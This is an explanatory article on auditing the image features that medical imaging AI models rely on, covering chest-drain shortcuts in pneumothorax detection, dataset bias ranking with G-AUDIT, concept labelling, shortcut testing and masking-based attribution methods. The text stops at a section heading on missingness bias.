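# Auditing which features medical imaging AI models rely on

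## What it means for a medical imaging model to rely on a feature

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes a picture of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a judgement about it, usually a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of some disease. Developers test these models by comparing the scores with doctors' diagnoses, and many models agree with the doctors very often. This agreement does not show which feature of the picture produced the score. It could be a tumour, a surgical device, a text marker in the corner of the film, or the noise pattern of one hospital's scanner. Auditors try to find out which features a model relies on. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues found in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most machine learning studies in the field do not report or test for reliance on features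 other than signs of the disease.

### How training picks out features

Nearly all of these models are neural networks. A scan enters the network as a grid of brightness values, and the network multiplies and adds those values through many layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, to produce a single score. Training sets the weights. The developer gathers images with labels (1 for the disease, 0 for its absence), runs each image through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the score gets further from the label. For a label *y* and a score *p*, the usual loss is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. A diseased image with a score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

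To auditors, a feature is any property of an input image that a model could use. Because the formula doesn't refer to lungs or medicine, the algorithm can lower the loss by using any feature that is more common among the 1s than among the 0s. A large, sharp feature of this kind may lower the loss sooner than a faint sign of disease would.

The labels make the problem worse because they rarely come from a doctor re-examining the image. NIH-CXR14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its makers used language-processing software to extract labels for 14 conditions from written radiology reports (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*). Such a label records what a report mentioned about a patient already in care, and the image also shows whatever the hospital had done for that patient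 by then.

### The chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Hospitals X-ray these patients both before and after treatment, so a collection like NIH-CXR14 contains many images labeled "pneumothorax" that also show a drain.

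*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that another researcher had trained on this collection to reproduce a well-known published model. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and measured the network's performance on each group.

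The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 over the whole test set, in line with the published model. It was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on images with drains.

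Patients with a chest drain least need an alert, because someone has already diagnosed the pneumothorax and started treatment. The condition can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated. Software of this kind is meant to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, a use that *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes for intensive and emergency care. The 2019 network was best at ranking patients who already had drains, for whom moving up the queue would change little.

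Those figures come from a single, older network, but the pattern has recurred. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained new models on CheXpert, a different public dataset, and had two data science students mark the drains. Models trained on 24,000 images scored 0.85 on patients with drains, 0.77 on patients without, and 0.81 on an even mixture.

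The gap between a model's scores on patients with and without drains depends heavily on which healthy images the auditor uses for comparison. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues always used X-rays with neither pneumothorax nor drain. Against those, a program that detected only drains would score 1 on the patients with drains, 0.5 on the patients without, and 0.75 on an even mixture. If 80% of the diseased patients had drains, as in the 2019 test set, the same program would score 0.90. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a newer model pre-trained on X-rays and medical text, and sorted the healthy images by drain as well. Nearly half of those images were labelled as having a drain. MedCLIP scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller, but it is weak evidence that newer models have stopped using drains, because a model cannot use a drain to distinguish diseased from healthy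 images when both show one. The drain labels on the healthy images were also unreliable. Another network had supplied them, and three of the five images the team inspected had a drain despite being labelled as having none.

### Shortcuts, groups and reliance

The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Doctors insert the drain after they diagnose the disease. A model that uses it can do well on every test drawn from the same source as the training data and still fail on patients who have not been treated yet.

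Because averages hide such failures, auditors often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Suppose 100 patients have pneumothorax, 80 with drains and 20 without. If the model flags 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, its accuracy on diseased patients is 84% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Some training methods optimize the worst group's performance instead of the average. Calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing the groups, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the patient information available to developers does not always match the groups in which models fail.

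A model can perform worse on one group of patients without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures on pelvic X-rays but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see. The difference between patients with and without drains could have a similar explanation, since doctors may leave small collapses undrained and small collapses are faint. Comparing the two groups cannot rule this out, because they also differ in other ways.

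Reliance therefore needs a stricter definition. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for a chest X-ray *x* that shows a drain, and let *x*′ be the same image with only the drain removed. The model relies on the drain, for that image, if *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*), and the difference measures how much. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers added skin markings to close-up photographs of lesions and a network's output flipped. The lesions were unchanged, so the markings must have caused the flip. Auditing is difficult mostly because it is hard to change one feature alone. A drain crosses ribs and lung, so erasing it means inventing what lay behind it.

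### Encoding without reliance

Encoding a feature is weaker than relying on it, but the two are easy to confuse. A model encodes a feature if the feature can be read from the model's internal activity, whether or not the output depends on the feature.

Suppose that the last layer of a small pneumothorax model computes two numbers from each X-ray. The number *a* is 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if the image came from scanner B and 0 if it came from scanner A. The model's score is σ(4*a* + 0*b* − 2), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An image with a visible edge scores 0.88 and an image without one scores 0.12, whichever scanner took it. This model encodes the scanner, because *b* identifies it every time, but does not rely on it, because changing *b* does not change the score. If the weight on *b* were 1.5 instead of 0, a healthy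 image would score 0.38 from scanner B and still 0.12 from scanner A. The model would then rely on the scanner, even though *a* and *b* would be the same as before. The same distinction would apply if *b* stood for the patient's sex.

The altered model also shows why group comparisons can miss reliance. The AUROC within each scanner is 1 before and after the change, because every diseased case still scores above every healthy case from the same scanner. AUROC depends only on ranking, and adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the ranking within that group. Calibration is more sensitive to this kind of shift. A model is well calibrated if, among all cases with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* have the disease, and inflating the scores from one scanner will usually break that match.

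For this reason, we cannot conclude that MedCLIP ignores sex just because Pedersen and colleagues found that its AUROC for pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14 hardly differed between women and men. Their calibration curves for pneumothorax on PadChest, a Spanish collection, showed no difference between the sexes, which is better evidence, though it rests on 82 diseased images.

### When the images change

Reliance on a shortcut can be harmless as long as the shortcut stays linked to the disease. The danger comes with distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained or audited on and those it now receives. A new scanner, a new hospital, or a change in how doctors treat the disease can cause such a shift.

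Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured such a shift by moving their models from CheXpert to NIH-CXR14 without retraining. On the even mixture, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74. The drop was much larger for patients without drains (0.77 to 0.66) than for those with them (0.85 to 0.81), perhaps because a drain looks much the same in any hospital while the subtler appearance of the lung varies more. The figures varied by around three points between training runs, so the difference between the two drops is more certain than the exact size of either.

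### Which models are in use

A deployed model is one that someone runs on real patients' images, whether a doctor or the patient reads the result. Some are commercial products authorised by a regulator. Others are consumer apps, such as those for skin photographs, or models that a hospital has built from its own archive.

Only authorised products have an official count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list, and Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the version of 4 September 2026. Of its 1,614 entries, 1,230 were in radiology. Each entry is one authorisation, so successive versions of a product count separately, and merging them leaves 1,195 distinct devices across all specialties. The list also includes 399 entries for scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in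 AI, most of which are counted under radiology. This equipment may use AI only to sharpen the image, so the number of products that flag disease on a scan is probably well below 1,230. Two products that do this are ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax and Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax, both listed with decisions from early 2022 in an older edition, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023).

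Authorisation is little evidence of which features a model relies on. About 96% of the entries came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Evidence of benefit is also scarce. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every device authorised by early December 2025 and found three with a study of outcomes such as death or readmission.

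### What the auditor can get at

How much an auditor can establish depends on whether they can access only the model's outputs, its outputs and weights, or its outputs, weights and training data.

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can submit images and read the scores. The auditor can compare groups of existing images and review the errors by eye, which is how the radiologist found the drain in 2019. The auditor can also submit edited copies of an image, or mask part of it and record how the score changes. Because reliance is defined by outputs, this access is in principle enough to establish it. An auditor who has only a log of past scores can't mask or edit images, because both require running the model again. Outsiders who examine a commercial product should expect to have output-only access. The public summaries on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*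 page omit most of what an application may contain, and the page's 2023 edition gave the length of a full submission as thousands or even tens of thousands of pages.

With access to the weights, an auditor can examine the model's internal activity and investigate any question about what the model encodes. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one feature or label from that activity. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network and trained each to predict the disease. The probes' confidence stayed low and flat for images with and without pneumothorax until the thirteenth block, then separated between the two groups from that block on. They interpreted this late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut such as a chest drain.

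A model's internal activity can also reveal features it may rely on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group pneumothorax images by similarity of internal activity, without telling it which images showed drains. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. On bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated images with metal hardware from the rest (29% in one cluster and 26% in the other), so failing to find a feature by clustering does not rule out that the model relies on it.

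With the training data, an auditor can count how often a suspect feature accompanies the label. Without that count, the auditor can show that a model relies on the drain but can only infer that the drain predicted the label during training, and a shortcut requires both. The auditor can also check the labels themselves; Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray in PadChest annotated with lung diseases. Finally, the auditor can remove the feature and retrain the model. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out every image with a chest drain and marked the location of the collapse in the remaining images. Its two systems still reached AUROCs above 0.94, as high as the 2019 network reached with the drains visible.

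## Choosing what to test and listing the suspect features

An audit often starts from a question too vague to test, such as whether a model is sound. The auditor has to replace it with a claim that a set of images could prove false. A usable claim includes the model version, the task, the patient population, the feature, the size of effect that matters, and how often a larger effect may occur (the tolerance). For example, an auditor might claim that when version 3.2 scores frontal chest X-rays of adult emergency patients for pneumothorax, erasing a visible chest drain lowers the score by more than 0.05 in at most 5% of the patients who have one.

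The version matters because retraining changes the weights and therefore the features that the model relies on. The population matters because drains are common in intensive care and rare among outpatients. The claim needs an effect size because nearly any edit moves the score a little, so without one the claim would almost always be false. The right size depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the hospital flags every patient who scores above 0.5, a drop of 0.05 can change the decision only for patients who scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and the auditor can count them. The auditor should fix both numbers before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to pick a tolerance that the model already meets.

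### Justified, unjustified and contested features

Nobody can test every feature, so the auditor lists candidate features and decides for each one whether reliance on it would be a fault. The decision is often easy. For example, a pneumothorax model should rely on the edge of the collapsed lung, not on a chest drain, a text marker or a scanner's noise pattern.

Age, sex and race are harder to classify as suspect or legitimate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that doesn't use this information may diagnose less well. But relying on it too heavily will make a model miss cases such as breast cancer in a man or melanoma in a dark-skinned person. Research teams classify these features differently. Pavlak, Drenkow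 and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, left age, sex and body site out of their ranking of suspect features in a skin-lesion collection because they considered them clinically relevant, but they kept skin tone and ranked it second.

Brown and colleagues propose a rule for contested features. The effect of age counts as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They treat race as a social category and regard any use of it as a probable shortcut. Users must define "considerably" themselves, which requires a medical and ethical judgement before the test begins. Brown and colleagues recommend consulting specialists, patient groups and the literature.

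### Where candidates come from

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues summarise three ways to find hidden groups of images. An auditor can label a sample for every feature they think of, look for patterns in the model's errors, or let a clustering algorithm sort the images. Labelling and error review depend on what the auditor already knows or happens to notice. Clustering depends less on the auditor but can miss a group, as it did with the metal hardware on bone X-rays.

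An auditor can also get a warning without listing suspect features, by hiding the part of the image that ought to matter. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained a network on full chest X-rays and tested it for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Its AUROC was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. When the team kept a rectangle around the lungs visible, rather than only the area inside their exact outline, the AUROC rose to 0.91. Much of the evidence therefore lay just outside the outline, but the test does not identify the feature, which could be a shortcut or the fluid itself.

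### Ranking candidates with G-AUDIT

Hospitals often record facts about each image, such as the year, the camera and the patient's age. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, uses these records to rank suspect features before anyone trains a model. Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A training set combines images from a cancer clinic, which often photographs lesions beside a ruler, with images from a general clinic that uses a different camera. A model can learn to associate the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera with cancer, but neither will help it assess a picture that a patient takes with a phone.

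A recorded attribute is a risk if it predicts the label and a network can read it from the image. Data AUDIT, developed by Pavlak and colleagues, measures both properties. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extends the method, under the name G-AUDIT, to text and tables.

Utility measures how much an attribute *A* reveals about the label *Y*. It is their mutual information:

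MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *A* is known. Suppose 500 of 1,000 skin images show cancer, and rulers appear in 200 of the cancer images and 50 of the benign ones. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Of the 250 images with a ruler, 80% show cancer, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Of the 750 without a ruler, 40% show cancer, which leaves 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.91 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.09 bits. G-AUDIT then adjusts this figure for chance and rescales it so that an attribute that fully determines the label scores 1.

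Detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image:

1. Split the dataset into parts, typically three.
2. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute.
3. Record its predictions, *Â*, for the part left out, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
4. Calculate the mutual information between *A* and *Â*.

In step 4, if rulers usually accompany cancer, a network can predict the ruler's presence by detecting the cancer, even if the ruler is outside the frame. When the disease shapes the image, as it usually does in diagnosis, the auditor therefore measures detectability among images with the same label, using CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = *H*(*Â* | *Y*) − *H*(*Â* | *A*, *Y*). When the data determine the label instead, this correction would create false associations, so G-AUDIT omits it.

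Pavlak and colleagues tested the correction with an "invisible artifact", an invented attribute that correlated with the diagnosis but did not change the images. Networks still predicted the attribute well above chance, but the corrected measure was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then added very faint noise to some images. The correction lost little sensitivity, since the corrected measure still detected noise so weak that a network could find it with an AUROC of only 0.71.

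Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Body site | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions ranked highest, probably because they reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original size from something else in the picture. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about malignancy in this collection.

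To estimate how much performance a model could lose at a given level of utility, the team stamped an artificial mark on images and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained models on these images and tested them on a set where the mark always appeared with the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the top-ranked attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the test set completely reversed its link to the label.

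The other datasets also contained features worth testing that a fairness review might overlook. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had more utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. Specialty can be a proxy for both, because the obstetric patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, the most detectable attributes included missing values, such as a missing temperature.

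G-AUDIT produces hypotheses about a dataset and does not test a particular model. A genuine sign of disease would also score high on both measures, so a specialist has to review the ranking. Drenkow and colleagues write that the method would have found the chest drain automatically, but it could do so only if someone had recorded which images show a drain. Nobody had done this for NIH-CXR14 until Oakden-Rayner's team labelled them.

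### Labelling features that nobody recorded

Models trained on images and text together can fill in some of the missing records. MONET is an early example for skin images. According to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), its developers trained it on over 100,000 pairs of dermatology images and texts from articles and textbooks. Training placed each image close to its own text and far from other texts in a shared numerical space. An auditor can then type a phrase such as "purple ink", and MONET scores every image by its closeness to that phrase. Comparing the average scores of malignant and benign images shows which concepts correlate with the label.

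In more than 70,000 skin images, MONET's developers found that orange stickers were more common among benign lesions because doctors had used them mainly on children. They also found that redness was associated with malignancy in images from Barcelona but with benign lesions in images from Vienna. A model trained on images from one city could therefore misinterpret redness in images from the other.

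MONET's labels are rough. Its average AUROC was 0.766 against dermatologists' annotations of 21 concepts, so a group of images it labels "with ulcer" will contain many without one. Such errors usually make a real gap between groups look smaller. The auditor should check a sample of the images by eye. MONET can also only label a feature if the auditor thinks of a phrase for it.

Newer models follow the same approach. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes DermLIP, a dermatology model whose text component had already learned from the biomedical literature. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) has extended concept labelling to X-ray, CT, MRI and other images with its model ConceptCLIP. Its developers argue that a model trained only on image–text pairs mostly learns the overall match between a picture and its description,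 not the finer concepts.

### Several shortcuts behind one attribute

An attribute such as sex can correspond to several visible features, and a model may use different ones in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to separate these features. It compares the audited model with a reference model, trained to predict the disease from sex-balanced data, and with a third model that predicts sex. All three have the same architecture.

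For each image, the method computes an attribution map for each model, a heat map that estimates how much each region contributed to the output. It ranks the regions within each map, giving a list *u* for the audited model, *v* for the sex model and *w* for the reference model. It then subtracts from *u* and *v* whatever *w* predicts and correlates the remainders:

ρ = corr(*r*<sub>*u*|*w*</sub>, *r*<sub>*v*|*w*</sub>)

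A high ρ means the audited model and the sex model emphasise similar regions beyond what the diagnosis explains. Each region's share of ρ gives a shortcut map, and a similar calculation maps the regions used for the diagnosis. An algorithm then sorts the images into groups with similar maps, using eight groups in the main experiments.

The team tested this on CheXpert with a deliberately skewed training set, in which 90% of the patients with effusion were women and 90% of those without it were men. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 37 to 41 percentage points for the audited models and 10 to 12 for the reference models. The shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, and the diagnosis maps highlighted the lungs. In skin images, where the attribute was the collection each image came from, the shortcut regions were more varied and sometimes overlapped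 the lesion, which is plausible because a camera affects the whole picture.

Hiding the highlighted regions gave mixed support for the CheXpert maps. In a transformer, hiding each group's shortcut regions narrowed the accuracy gap by 7 points, while hiding random regions widened it by 23. In a convolutional network, hiding either set of regions narrowed the gap by about 6 points, so the maps did no better than chance. The method also handles only one named attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidate attributes by first running algorithms that search for groups of images on which the model makes many errors.

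### Comparing groups of existing images

The easiest way to test a suspect feature is to compare groups of existing images, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with the drains.

The invented model from earlier detects 76 of 80 pneumothoraces with a drain and 8 of 20 without. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) is therefore 84% overall but 40% in the untreated patients. The 40% is imprecise because it comes from only 20 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%. The interval for the treated patients runs from 88% to 98%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups.

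The size of the collapse may be a better one, since small collapses are fainter and less often drained. The table uses two invented hospitals, which both produce the totals above, to show how an auditor can check this.

| Detected | Large, drain | Small, drain | Large, no drain | Small, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 74 of 74 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 18 |
| Hospital B | 68 of 70 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 |

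At hospital A, the model detects every large collapse and a third of the small ones, whether or not the patient has a drain, so size explains the whole gap in detection rates between patients with and without drains. At hospital B, size cannot explain the gap, because the model detects 80% of the small collapses with a drain and 27% of those without.

Matching applies this idea to several differences at once. For each patient without a drain, the auditor finds one with a drain who is similar in collapse size, age, scanner and anything else likely to affect the score, and compares only these pairs. The auditor matches on the collapse size visible in the image, because a working drain lets the lung re-expand. Matching uses up images quickly (hospital B has only ten small collapses with drains), and it removes only recorded differences. A gap that remains after matching is therefore good evidence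 that the model relies on the drain, but not proof.

Images that show a drain but no remaining lung collapse are worth comparing separately with other images that show no collapse. If the model flags the images with drains far more often, the size of the collapse cannot be the reason, though other traces of recent illness could be.

An auditor who compares many features will find some gaps by chance, and automated tools have the same problem. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) collected over 20 detection methods and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three flagged a shortcut every time in data that contained none. Requiring seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods flagged. The toolkit also tests for information about age, sex or race that remains in a model's internal activity once the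 label is known. Finding such information shows that the model encodes it but does not establish that the model relies on it.

### Retraining as a test

Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the model's fairness changes too. They gave a network a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, errors in the predicted age also adjust the layers that both outputs share. Multiplying these adjustments by a positive number strengthens the network's encoding of age, and multiplying them by a negative number weakens it. The team trained five models with each of 25 multipliers, for a total of 125. For each model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could predict age from the last layer's output and how much the model's error rates varied with age. If unfairness rises with the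 encoding of age across these models, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

For effusion on NIH-CXR14, the correlation was weak (0.22) but statistically significant. The team then removed images until the patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. In a version of the dataset balanced for age, the correlation was no longer significant. For enlarged hearts on CheXpert, unfairness correlated with the encoding of race at 0.47.

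The models' predictions for acne were also unfair by age, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation was 0.18 and not significant (*p* = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. That conclusion is fragile because 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that how well a model encodes a feature is a poor guide to how much it relies on that feature. Among effusion models that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after skewed training.

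Shortcut testing requires the training data and the means to train many models, which an outside auditor rarely has. It shows whether a training procedure tends to produce a shortcut, but not how strongly the released model relies on it. Disease severity can also confound the test if older patients tend to have more advanced disease.

### Whether outcome testing is enough

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to know how a medical model reaches its decisions. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously testing models on data from the developer's own hospital and other hospitals instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* the same year, also opposes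 requiring explanations, because most existing models would need a second model to produce them after the fact. Doctors already rely on trial results to prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms are unknown.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call this a "false dichotomy" in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, because developers should test their models thoroughly in any case. They concede that the criticism is reasonable for images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But they note that Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanation methods for studying a model's general behaviour, which is what an audit does. Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of the 2021 critique, also led the study that exposed the chest drain problem.

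The better argument for auditing is that performance tests can miss a shortcut. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that detected COVID-19 partly from the patient's position during the scan. DeGrave's team concluded that testing on outside data was not enough to ensure reliability. A pneumothorax model that relies on drains could do well at a second hospital because patients there have drains too. A trial that measured patients' health might reveal the harm, but Lunde found that hardly any authorised device has had one.

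An audit can also improve the trial. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers use explanation methods to discard implausible models early and to choose which variables to balance between trial arms. After an audit, investigators testing a pneumothorax model would know to recruit enough patients without chest drains and to report those patients' results separately.

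## Masking and sampling parts of the image

In masking, the auditor hides part of an image, runs the model again and records how the output changes. The patient, the scanner and the rest of the image stay the same, so masking avoids the main weakness of group comparisons, which is that the patients differ in other ways too.

If the auditor already suspects a feature and knows where it is, two runs per image are enough, one with the feature visible and one with it hidden. Searching for unknown features takes more work, and hiding regions one at a time can mislead. Suppose an X-ray shows two drains, and the model gives a score of 0.60 if it sees either or both and 0.10 if it sees neither. Hiding one drain changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time search would clear both. The usual solution is to hide random combinations:

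1. Divide the image into regions. These can be squares, patches of similar pixels, or anatomical objects such as lung nodules.
2. Choose a random subset of regions to keep and hide the rest, for example by painting them grey or black.
3. Run the model on the masked copy and record the score.
4. Repeat many times, then estimate each region's effect from the scores.

### LIME, RISE and Shapley values

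Three well-known methods follow this procedure. They differ in how they choose the subsets and how they turn the scores into one number per region.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels and describes each masked copy by a list *z*, with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one. The formula *g*(*z*) is a constant plus a weight for each visible patch. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

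Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the model's score for the masked copy, and π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original. To keep the result readable, LIME gives weights to only a few patches (ten in the paper's image example) and reports those weights as the explanation.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed, skips the formula and averages the masks. It draws a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7, in which each cell is visible with probability *p*, usually one half. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smoothing the edges between cells, and crops it at a random offset. After multiplying the image by *N* such masks, it calculates the importance of each pixel λ:

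*S*(λ) = (1 / *Np*) Σ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ(λ)

Here *x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ is the image under mask *i*, and *M*ᵢ(λ) is the mask's value at pixel λ. The result is approximately the model's average score when that pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains this interpretation.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In an image, a region's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output over all orders in which the regions can be revealed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought it and several other methods into one framework called SHAP, and showed that only one measure within a broad class of importance measures has a certain set of desirable properties. Because there are so many orders, auditors sample them, using an algorithm that *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based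 Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) set out for games in general. The algorithm draws a random order, starts with every region hidden, reveals the regions one by one and records how much the output changes each time. After many orders, it averages the changes for each region.

Suppose an X-ray has three regions: the lung field (L), a drain (D) and a side marker (M), a letter showing the patient's left or right side. The model's score is 0.10 with nothing visible, 0.30 with L, 0.60 with D and 0.70 with both. M never changes the score. The three regions can be revealed in six orders. In the three where L comes before D, revealing L raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. In the other three, L raises it from 0.60 to 0.70, a gain of 0.10. The Shapley value of L is its average gain over all six orders, 0.15. D adds 0.50 when it comes before L and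 0.40 when it comes after, so its value is 0.45. The value of M is 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for the blank one, which here is 0.60.

The same scores give different numbers under the other methods.

| Method | L | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| LIME, all masked copies weighted equally | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
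| LIME, only copies with at most one region hidden | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RISE, each region visible half the time | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.425 |

RISE gives the irrelevant marker a value of 0.425 because that is the average score over all masked copies. A RISE value can therefore be interpreted only relative to the rest of the map. LIME's result depends on how sharply it reduces the weight of copies as they differ more from the original.

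The simple two-run test is still needed for a named feature. If the audit's claim is about how much erasing the drain lowers the score, the answer for this image is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The Shapley value is higher, at 0.45, because it also counts what the drain adds when the lung is hidden, which never happens in a clinic. Shapley values are more useful for finding features the model may rely on, especially when either of two regions can raise the score without the other. In the example with two drains, each gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

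### What sampling costs

A 7 × 7 grid has 49 regions and about 560 trillion possible masked copies, so any practical result is an estimate. Maleki and colleagues show how to limit its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range *r* within which a region's effect must lie. To get one Shapley value within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

*m* ≥ *r*² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

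random orders. A score between 0 and 1 can rise or fall by at most 1 when a region appears, so *r* is 2. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 4 × 3.69 / 0.005, or about 2,950 orders. Halving the error would take four times as many.

Each order requires running the model on 48 partly masked copies, so calculating the 49 values for a single X-ray takes about 142,000 runs. An audit set of 500 images would take 71 million. The 95% confidence level applies to each value separately. For 95% confidence in all 49 at once, the auditor would need roughly twice as many orders.

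Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for effects anywhere between −1 and 1. In the three-region example, the effect of the lung field is always 0.10 or 0.20. An auditor who knew the variance of this effect in advance could use Chebyshev's inequality instead and would need only 20 orders. In practice, many people calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the sample, assuming a normal distribution. Maleki and colleagues caution that the error of this approximation is unknown for any finite sample. The approximation may be good enough for a search, but a formal guarantee needs a bound that holds for the actual number of samples.

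RISE has the same problem without a stated bound. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found some maps were noisy.

### Missingness bias

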